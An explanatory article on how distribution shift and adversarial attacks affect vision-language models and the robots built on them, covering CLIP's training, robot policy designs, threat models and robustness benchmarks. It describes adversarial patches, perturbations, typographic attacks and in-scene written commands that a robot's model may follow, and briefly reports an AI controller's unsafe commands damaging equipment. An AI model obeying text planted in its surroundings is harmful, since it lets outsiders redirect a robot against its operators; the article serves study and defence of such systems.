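# Distribution shift and adversarial attacks on vision-language models, and what they do to robots

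## Vision-language models and the robots built on them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and either measures how well they match or answers in text. Developers train VLMs on very large collections of images and text from the web, and the models can name objects that nobody labelled for them by hand. This ability appeals to robot builders because an ordinary house holds more kinds of object than a robotics laboratory can photograph and label. Robotic arms, humanoids, drones and driving systems now contain VLMs or parts of them.

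VLMs share two weaknesses with other neural networks. Their accuracy can fall under distribution shift, when a camera's images differ from the images they learned from. They are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image or an object to make a model err. Either weakness leads to a wrong sentence in a chatbot but can cause a wrong movement in a robot, and how directly it does so depends on where the VLM is in the robot's control system.

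### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

Many of these systems descend from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images, each paired with accompanying text from the web. CLIP learned from these captions, whereas image classifiers at the time usually learned a fixed list of categories, often the 1,000 in the ImageNet dataset, and could not name anything outside it.

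CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training adjusts the encoders so that the arrows for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this agreement as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

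For a batch of $N$ images with embeddings $u_i$ and $N$ captions with embeddings $v_j$, the similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

and the quantity that training makes as small as possible, the contrastive loss, is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

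The left-hand term measures how well the model picks the matching caption for an image, and the right-hand term measures how well it picks the matching image for a caption. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count.

Three images and three captions are enough to work it through. Suppose that the two encoders, partway through training, give these (invented) cosine similarities:

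| | "a white mug" | "a white bowl" | "a hammer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Image of the bowl | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Image of the hammer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Let $\tau$ be 0.1, which multiplies every similarity by ten. The mug image then scores 3, 2 and 1 against the three captions. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, and the right caption's share of their sum is 0.67, which contributes $-\log 0.67 = 0.41$ to the loss. For the bowl image, the right caption's share is only 0.57, because "a white mug" scores nearly as high, and the contribution is 0.55. The hammer image is easier to match, so its caption's share is 0.82 and the contribution is 0.20. The three contributions average 0.39. For the captions, calculated down the columns, the shares are 0.57, 0.69 and 0.79, and the contributions also average 0.39, so the loss is 0.39. Guessing among three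 would give $\log 3$, about 1.10. The training algorithm then adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the values on the table's diagonal and lower the rest, and moves on to another batch.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the correct pairings with more than a billion wrong ones. Training also adjusted $\tau$, starting from 0.07, and they capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. A multiplier that large can turn a small difference in cosine similarity into near-certainty. For the mug image above, it would give the caption a probability of 0.99995, although the caption's cosine similarity is only 0.10 higher than that of "a white bowl".

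To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes one caption per candidate ("a photo of a mug", "a photo of a bowl") and picks the caption CLIP scores as most similar to the picture. Adding a category requires no retraining. CLIP can also read some text, since captions often repeat the words on a sign or a package. Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition among the tasks it learns. Writing in a picture therefore counts as evidence about what the picture shows, so anyone could influence the classification by writing on an object.

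### From matching captions to answering questions and moving arms

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write them. VLMs that answer questions can write text because they join an image encoder to a large language model. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the usual construction. The image encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces an embedding for each. A small network, the projector, converts those embeddings into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence, and developers train the whole system to predict the next piece of text.

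A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movements. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and elsewhere built OpenVLA by further training Prismatic, a question-answering VLM, on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Prismatic has two image encoders. SigLIP is closely related to CLIP, while DINOv2 learned from images without captions and adds lower-level information about where things are. Each encoder turns the same 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 embeddings. The model joins these pairwise, and the projector passes the result to Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

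Llama 2 produces text, so the OpenVLA researchers encoded movements as text. Each action consists of seven numbers that control how the hand shifts and turns and what the gripper does. For each number, they took the range between the 1st and 99th percentile in the training data and divided it into 256 equal bins. If sideways shifts ran from −2 to +2 centimetres, one bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. They overwrote the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with these bins. OpenVLA outputs seven of these entries, software converts them back into numbers, and the arm moves. The cycle repeats with a new picture about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card.

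Builders of question-answering VLMs often freeze the image encoder, leaving it unchanged during training. This worked badly for OpenVLA, and the researchers found it crucial to train the encoder on robot data too. They suspected that the published encoders captured too little fine spatial detail. OpenVLA's encoder is therefore a modified version of the public SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders. This matters for attacks because an error found in the public versions may not appear in the robot's.

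SigLIP has since become a common choice. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) finds that most VLA models use encoders pretrained on image-text pairs, either in CLIP's style or with SigLIP. The two differ mainly in the loss. CLIP makes the captions in a batch compete for each image, whereas SigLIP takes each cell of a table like the one above separately and predicts whether that image and caption match.

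The output end has changed more. Many newer VLA models replace the action "words" with an action expert, a smaller network that produces a sequence of movements at once. It usually works by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and uses the VLM's internal representations to shift them towards a plausible movement in a few steps. The company Physical Intelligence builds its π series this way. Its π0 model combines SigLIP (400 million parameters) with the language model Gemma (2.6 billion), according to *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025). The later model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) attaches an 860-million-parameter action expert to Google's Gemma 3 and outputs joint angles at 50 per second.

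In such designs the action expert often has no direct access to the image. The one in *VLAFlow* (2026), a framework built on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL, reuses what the VLM has computed instead of encoding the image again. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) concludes that in π0.5 and a similar model, how well instructions connect to the scene depends entirely on the VLM backbone. If the backbone confuses the mug with the bowl, the action expert cannot check the image to correct the mistake.

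Findings about CLIP's relatives carry over less obviously to some robots. The policy in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) keeps vision and language in separate networks and uses DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, for images. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) reports that some world-action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as what to do, build on video generators.

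### Three ways a robot can depend on a VLM

In a modular robot, the VLM only names objects, while separate programs find them, keep a map, plan and move. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes a simulated household robot of this kind. Its detector, DETIC, draws a box around each object. CLIP compares the contents of the box with the name of the object that the robot should fetch, and if the similarity passes a threshold, CLIP's label replaces the detector's. The software writes the label into a three-dimensional map that the planner later consults, so a wrong name persists after the object has left the camera's view. The standard version of this robot, HomeRobot, uses DETIC alone. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP in order to study it, and their robot is a test rig rather than a product, though they cite earlier systems such as EmbCLIP and TidyBot as precedents for the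 design.

**As the backbone of a VLA model.** OpenVLA, the π models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 are all VLA models built on a VLM. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the Google model can control a complete humanoid. A VLA model can turn images into movement without producing a label, map or written plan that a person could inspect. Google pairs its VLA with another VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which talks with people, splits a job into steps, calls on the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress. A robot that uses both models depends on VLMs for planning as well as movement.

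Researchers have also used general chat models to control robots directly, with no robot-specific training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this arrangement by two rules: no other trained model stands between the language model and the robot, and the language model's weights stay unchanged. Ordinary geometry software converts the requested hand position into joint angles. The idea is older than the current models. The paper cites work from 2024 in which GPT-4 generated the path of a robot's hand point by point, though that work relied on separate models to detect and outline the objects.

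Direct control of robots by language models went from rarely working to being competitive within months. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues reported in *Claude plays robotics* that the models they tried completed between 0 and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when commanding an arm directly. In September, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 42 simulated tasks of a different benchmark, RoboDojo. It succeeded in 22.48% of trials on average, ahead of all 40 publicly listed robot policies (a policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that picks a robot's next action). GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88% through the same interface, so Astra's result does not hold for language models in general. Astra did well on tasks that depended on understanding meaning but poorly on tasks that required precision. On real arms, its unsafe commands damaged equipment even without an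 attack.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest hardware test so far. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each controlled a two-armed robot with one camera overhead and one on each wrist. At each step, the model received camera images and arm readings, then specified a position, orientation and gripper opening for each arm. Software clipped any request beyond the arms' limits and restricted how far an arm could move in one action. Each trial ended after at most 40 actions. The best models earned 45 to 48% of the available credit, most of it for partial progress.

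The three arrangements also differ in how much outsiders know about the encoder, which matters because an attacker who has the encoder can test attacks on it beforehand.

| System | Role of the VLM | What is public about its image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Iranmanesh and Liu's household robot (2026) | Object recogniser | CLIP, unmodified, open weights |
| OpenVLA (2024) | VLA backbone | SigLIP and DINOv2, open weights, undisclosed training data |
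| π0.5 (2025) | VLA backbone | SigLIP |
| VLAFlow (2026) | VLA backbone | The encoder inside Qwen3-VL-4B, open weights |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (2026) | VLA backbone | Builds on Gemma models; the model card names no encoder |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | Planner above a VLA | Builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash; the model card names no encoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Direct controller | No encoder publicly known |

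Little is public about the architectures of the closed models. For architecture, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) say they know nothing about the architectures or weights of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Outsiders can only infer from these models' behaviour whether they contain anything like CLIP.

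### A dirty lens, a moved camera and a printed patch

A robot arm at a kitchen counter might be trained to put a white mug in the sink, using thousands of clear pictures taken from the position of the camera above it.

Grease on a robot's camera lens can blur the outline of a mug and hide part of the counter. This is an example of image corruption, which is degradation that nobody designed to deceive, such as fog, glare or sensor noise. Image corruption is a type of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

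Moving a robot's camera causes a distribution shift even if the pictures stay sharp. If someone knocks the camera ten centimetres to the left while wiping the lens, a person would still recognise a mug at once, and CLIP very likely would too. But the arm learned to reach a certain way for a mug at a certain place in the picture, and that link no longer holds. For a robot, this may be worse than image corruption. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of open robot policies, distinguishes changed lighting, which alters appearance, from a moved camera, which alters how the picture relates to the geometry that the action needs. Testing encoders on labels alone would miss this difference.

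On the third day the camera is back in place and the lens is clean, but a visitor has left a printed square of coloured blotches next to the sink. A person might mistake it for a coaster, but it is an adversarial patch, a pattern the visitor computed to make the robot's model err whenever the patch is in view. If the visitor had access to the image file, they might be able to use an adversarial perturbation instead, a change spread over the whole picture that is too faint for people to notice.

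It would be wrong to say that the patch differs from the grease because it is stranger. Both are unlike the training pictures. They differ in who selected them. Grease lands where it lands, so the useful question about it is how often the model errs on average over the smears that occur. An attacker searches for the worst case. In symbols, with a model $f$, an image $x$, its correct answer $y$ and a measure of error $\mathcal{L}$, the attacker looks for

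$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to any one pixel value. A patch works under a different limit: its pixels may take any printable colour but must stay inside a small area. Good average performance under random noise says little about this maximum. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, make a related point about consequences. An obstacle that a robot misses by accident and one that it misses because of a patch may cause identical collisions, but the first is a failure of safety alone and the second also one of security.

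### What attackers want, know and can touch

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack has to cause a particular one. The table of similarities shows why targeted attacks are usually harder. To make CLIP mislabel the mug image, an attacker only has to close the gap of 0.10 between the correct label and "a white bowl". To make CLIP choose "a hammer", the attacker has to close a gap of 0.20 and also keep the similarity for "a white bowl" below that for "a hammer". For a robot, this is roughly the difference between making it fail at a task and making it do something the attacker chose.

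In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe results. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box case in between, where the attacker knows the architecture or the robot's interfaces but not all the parameters. Transfer blurs the line between white-box and black-box attacks, because an attack computed on one model sometimes works on another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues assume an attacker who can practise on public encoders but has no inside knowledge of the target, a commercial model.

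A digital attack changes the image data after the camera has recorded them, so the attacker needs access to the robot's software or to a service that accepts uploads. A physical attack changes the scene, such as by adding a printed patch. It needs no access to the software, but the patch has to keep working despite printing flaws, shadows, changes in distance and viewing angle, and a camera that may be moving. Many studies fall in between and render a patch in a simulator, where the viewing angle varies but there are no printing or lens flaws.

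Attacks that use written words need their own category. A typographic attack uses writing to make the model misrecognize an object, such as a label reading "bowl" on a mug. A written command in the scene, such as "put the mug on the floor," can work even when the model reads it correctly. Liu and colleagues describe the fault as treating text from the surroundings as an instruction to follow.

Studies usually summarise an attack by its success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The goal varies between studies and may be a wrong label, a deviating movement, a failed task or the wrong object placed in the sink. An attack that nearly always produces a wrong label may rarely make a robot put the wrong object in the sink.

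### From an encoder's error to harm

The concern about VLMs in robots rests on an inference in four steps:

1. Image encoders err on unfamiliar, degraded or deliberately altered images.
2. Robots reuse these encoders, or close relatives of them.
3. The errors pass through the rest of the system and change what the robot does.
4. The changed actions do harm.

Evidence for one step does not automatically support the next, because robot training may alter an encoder enough that errors in the public version disappear or new ones arise. A robot also works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next picture. Liu and colleagues stress that a small error can grow this way, since a slightly wrong movement leads to a less familiar view, which leads to a worse movement. The loop can also reveal a mistake. In tests by Leet and colleagues, a robot's gripper gave the same reading when it pinched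 the thin wall of a bowl as when it closed on nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper to check, while the weaker ones often let go of the bowl.

Further barriers, such as the limits on reach and travel in that same experiment, may keep a wrong action from injuring someone or breaking an object. In its model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind recommends separate controllers to avoid collisions and limit force, plus safety mechanisms in the hardware. Dropping a mug, delivering it to the wrong place and striking a person are all wrong actions, but they require different evidence.

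## How CLIP performs on unfamiliar and degraded images

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet used to lose accuracy when the same kinds of object were photographed differently. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP lost far less. The argument that pretrained image encoders are robust starts with that result, and much of the later research has tested how broadly the result holds.

### CLIP and an ImageNet network on five test sets

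Researchers measure natural distribution shift with test sets of unaltered pictures that keep ImageNet's categories but change something about the images. Five of these sets recur:

- ImageNetV2 is a fresh collection whose makers followed the original ImageNet procedure closely.
- ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories.
- ImageNet Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.
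- ObjectNet contains everyday objects that crowd workers photographed against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that its makers kept because ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got them wrong.

OpenAI tested CLIP zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet itself. ResNet-101, a network trained on those labels, scores the same, which makes the two easy to compare. The table compares OpenAI's 2021 figures for CLIP with the ResNet-101 scores listed in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

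| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | ResNet-101 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 64.3 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2 | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 32.6 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 2.7 | 74.5 |

The ImageNet-A row exaggerates CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101, because that set was built from images that a close relative of ResNet-101 misclassified. The other rows don't have this bias. ObjectNet is probably the most relevant set for a household robot, since mugs in real kitchens lie on their sides and stand in front of varied clutter. Across these five sets and two more made from video frames, OpenAI calculated that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift.

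### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

A classifier that improves on ImageNet usually improves on the shifted sets too, so a good score on sketches may only show that a model recognises things well in general. Effective robustness removes that part. It is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that its ImageNet score would predict:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

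The function $\beta$ comes from plotting the ImageNet accuracy of many ImageNet-trained networks against their accuracy on shifted data. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes show the logit of accuracy, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit by only 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70, which is reasonable because the latter halves the errors.

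ResNet-101 has the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, so its 25.2% accuracy on sketches approximates the line's prediction for CLIP. CLIP's actual accuracy is 60.2%, which gives an effective robustness of about 35 points. Fitting the line to many networks would change this figure somewhat, since no single network sits exactly on it.

Adapting CLIP to a particular dataset can easily erode this advantage. When OpenAI's researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 4.7 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that effective robustness declines almost steadily during fine-tuning. Training on robot demonstrations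 is also fine-tuning, so a published encoder may lose its robustness in the process.

An average over test sets also hides which changes a model tolerates. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 models that had no image-text training, using ImageNet pictures labelled for ten visual factors. On six factors, including unusual colour, texture and size, the CLIP models did better than the trend among the other models would predict from overall accuracy. On pose and partial view, they did worse than predicted. A robot reaching past its own gripper for a mug that has fallen over would face both problems. The result is somewhat at odds with CLIP's lead on ObjectNet, where rotation and viewpoint also vary, but ObjectNet changes the background too, and the two comparisons use different reference scores.

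### The images mattered more than the captions

CLIP differed from the ImageNet networks in at least five ways: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used at test time, and the contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. Earlier experiments had already tested the effect of the number of images. Training on a random fraction of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line relating accuracy on standard images to accuracy on shifted ones.

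To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and category labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet pictures back to the photo site Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They trained a small CLIP model on the pictures and this text, and an ordinary classifier with the same kind of image encoder on the same pictures and their labels. Both models fell on the same line relating accuracy on standard images to accuracy on shifted ones, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the small CLIP model with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

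That experiment might not show how captions affect a strong model, because its best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, far below 76%. The same team also tried training without a language model on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They first trained an encoder on the images alone, then taught it categories using 1.7 million images whose captions contained a category's name. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

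Changing the wording of the test captions in more than a hundred ways made no difference beyond what mixing random guesses into the answers could produce. Contrastive training on ImageNet's pictures also brought little or no robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness is the images it was trained on. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use a huge variety of pictures that nobody has labelled.

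In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on images from six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Shutterstock, Wikipedia, and the web collections LAION and Conceptual Captions. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same linear relationship between accuracy on that test and accuracy on ImageNet.

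When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on half Flickr and half LAION images, its robustness fell between that of models trained on either source alone, even after they doubled the total from 15 to 30 million images. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models also gave intermediate robustness. These training sets were small compared with OpenAI's 400 million images, and overall accuracy can still rise as a training set grows. But adding many web images to a well-chosen set could weaken the robustness it was chosen for.

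### A different reference test removes most of the advantage

Effective robustness treats ImageNet as the familiar test set and the other test sets as unfamiliar. This is right for ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet. But ImageNet is slightly unfamiliar to CLIP, so CLIP's ImageNet score understates its accuracy on images like those it was trained on and makes its other scores look surprisingly high.

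In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that which models appear more robust can depend on the reference set. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference set was drawn from YFCC. Each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was the same in both comparisons, and only the accuracy predicted from the reference set changed.

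Their remedy uses both references at once, and so replaces the line with a plane:

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

Here $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, $y$ is its accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training source, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. For the CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained on LAION images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. The change was larger for public CLIP models that others trained on LAION. Their apparent advantage fell from 38.9 points to −1.3 on sketches and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R.

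CLIP can still be good at sketches despite this result. If a model names 60% of sketches correctly, that accuracy matters to a robot builder choosing between two encoders, regardless of what was expected. The result does change what to expect in new conditions. A general resistance to shift should carry over to kinds of image that nobody has tested, but there is less reason to expect that if CLIP does well on sketches because it does well on web images of all kinds. The method also needs a test set that matches the training data, so it can't be used on OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training set is private.

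### Sketches in the training data

The simplest explanation for CLIP's scores would be that it had trained on the test images or very similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION's 400 million images, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with nothing much like them in LAION to as high as 69% on sketches with a duplicate there.

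To test how much CLIP's accuracy depends on training images that resemble the test images, researchers removed every web image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, then retrained CLIP from scratch. For ImageNet Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. Accuracy on sketches fell modestly, from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ImageNet. The trend for networks trained on ImageNet predicts roughly 14% on sketches at that score, so the retrained model's effective robustness was still about 31 points.

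Removing lookalikes still leaves many other drawings in the training set, however. If a test picture is a sketch of a dog, the filter removes very similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats, from which a model might still learn how drawings represent objects. A year later, some of the same researchers estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) that at least 6.4% of the filtered training set, around 11 million images, consisted of drawings, paintings and other renditions.

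This time they set out to remove all renditions and keep only photographs. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to tell the two styles apart, setting them strictly enough to be right about 98% of the time. This left 57 million photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

| Training images for CLIP (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
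|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell to less than half of what it had been. That proportion stayed nearly constant as the training set grew from 4 to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone would not fix the problem. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions restored this accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on photographs. The photographs-only model still got 17.8% of renditions right, far above chance, so some of what it learned carried over.

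This is the strongest evidence of the group, because the experiment changed one property of the training data and kept the size and method the same. It also fits Shi and colleagues' finding that good performance on sketches is predictable from performance on web images because web images include sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected other styles to behave similarly but left the tests to later work. Pictures from a camera on a robot's wrist, a few centimetres from the rim of a bowl, are presumably rarer on the web than drawings of dogs, and CLIP's performance on drawings is weak evidence of how it handles such close-ups.

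### ImageNet-C and corrupted images

Images degraded by grease, fog or sensor noise need a different kind of test. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, uses software to degrade ordinary ImageNet test pictures. It has fifteen corruptions: three kinds of noise; defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur; snow, frost and fog; and changes in brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so every picture has 75 degraded versions.

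In this design, the clean picture and its correct label are known, so any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption. But software fog only imitates real fog, which thickens with distance and comes with dim light and wet lenses. The seven test sets OpenAI used in 2021 contained no such artificial corruptions.

Wang and colleagues ran six CLIP models on ImageNet-C in 2024 and did not find the advantage that CLIP shows on natural shifts. The CLIP models did worse than standard networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. However, CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder was already 16 points behind before any corruption, scoring 59.9% on clean ImageNet pictures against 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues describe effective robustness as comparable and absolute accuracy as lower, so CLIP did not clearly degrade faster than the standard networks, but it had no special resistance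 either. Their headline average, a deficit of 11.8%, also includes adversarial attacks, so it does not measure the effect of corruption alone. They did not test the largest CLIP model, which produced OpenAI's best figures.

They suspected that artificially corrupted pictures were missing from the web data. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of VLMs' basic abilities, suggests nearly the opposite, that VLMs tolerate many common corruptions because large training sets are full of them. Both explanations assume that models handle what they trained on, but they differ on whether the training data included corrupted images.

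*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that as corruption gets worse, CLIP's embeddings of pictures of different things move closer together. This could quickly make a confident label uncertain. In the invented mug example, a lead of 0.10 in similarity over "a white bowl" made "a white mug" nearly certain. If blur shrank that lead to 0.01, the probability of "a white mug" would fall to about 73%, and a further small error could put "a white bowl" ahead.

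### Current VLMs under blur, noise, weather and compression

VLMs that answer questions add a language model, which might make up for a poor picture by reasoning about what is likely. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested this on open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered pictures in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths, for 133 settings. Their main comparison covers nine models answering multiple-choice questions, 869 from MMBench, a general test, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions in many subjects.

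First, though, they took the pictures away altogether. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model that barely uses the picture cannot lose much when the picture gets worse, so a small loss on MMMU-Pro may have nothing to do with good vision. Saxena and colleagues therefore also express each loss as a share of what the picture was worth:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

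At 100%, the corrupted picture is no better than none.

The most damaging alterations on MMBench were those that moved or interpolated pixels. Strong upsampling, which resizes a picture and fills in new pixels, removed 65.6% of the picture's value on average. Strong elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the picture, removed 53.8%, and strong zoom blur removed 24.7%. The worst of the 133 settings for each model lowered its score by between 26 and 34 percentage points. Mild glass blur, which jumbles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered scores by 8.1 points, while severe darkening, which looks far worse to a person, lowered them by 1.6. No weather effect was among the six most damaging settings.

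Some of these results need careful interpretation. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1, but the benchmark kept the original questions and answers. Inversion changes the right answer to a question about a car's colour, so a model that describes the altered picture accurately gets no credit. Mild glass blur also lowered scores more than strong glass blur, which is odd and may result from how the benchmark sets the three strengths. The upsampling result is harder to attribute to the benchmark's design. OpenAI's researchers had noticed a hint of it in 2021, when CLIP gave surprisingly low similarity to two copies of the same finely textured picture that had been resized with different software.

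Saxena and colleagues suspect that distortion does more harm than darkening because the encoder cuts images into small squares. Darkening leaves the pattern inside each square intact, whereas distortion rearranges it. They did not test this directly, but a result from Tu and colleagues is at least consistent with it. CLIP models with convolutional encoders, which do not divide images into squares this way, were more robust than the others to corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects. Robot software also resizes camera images before encoding them, to 224 by 224 pixels in OpenVLA's case. Switching to a camera with a different resolution or updating the resizing code might therefore do more harm than expected.

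Studies disagree about compression and ordinary blur. Saxena and colleagues found that models often coped with heavy noise and compression. But *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) reported that JPEG compression and motion blur sharply reduced performance across the models tested. Different tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli compared written descriptions with reference captions, so missing a detail lowers the score, whereas a model can miss most details and still answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The results of *Response Wide Shut?* fall in between. Noise, motion blur, defocus and snow were among the corruptions that affected its models most.

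A model's answers can also understate the damage from corruption. *Response Wide Shut?* found that corrupting a picture visibly affected the models' internal representations of it, but these effects did not fully show up in their answers. The study links this to the models' broader difficulty in carrying visual information into their answers, even when the picture is clean. A VLA model whose action expert works from the internal representations rather than the answers may therefore be more vulnerable to corruption than the same VLM's answers suggest, though the experiment involved no robots.

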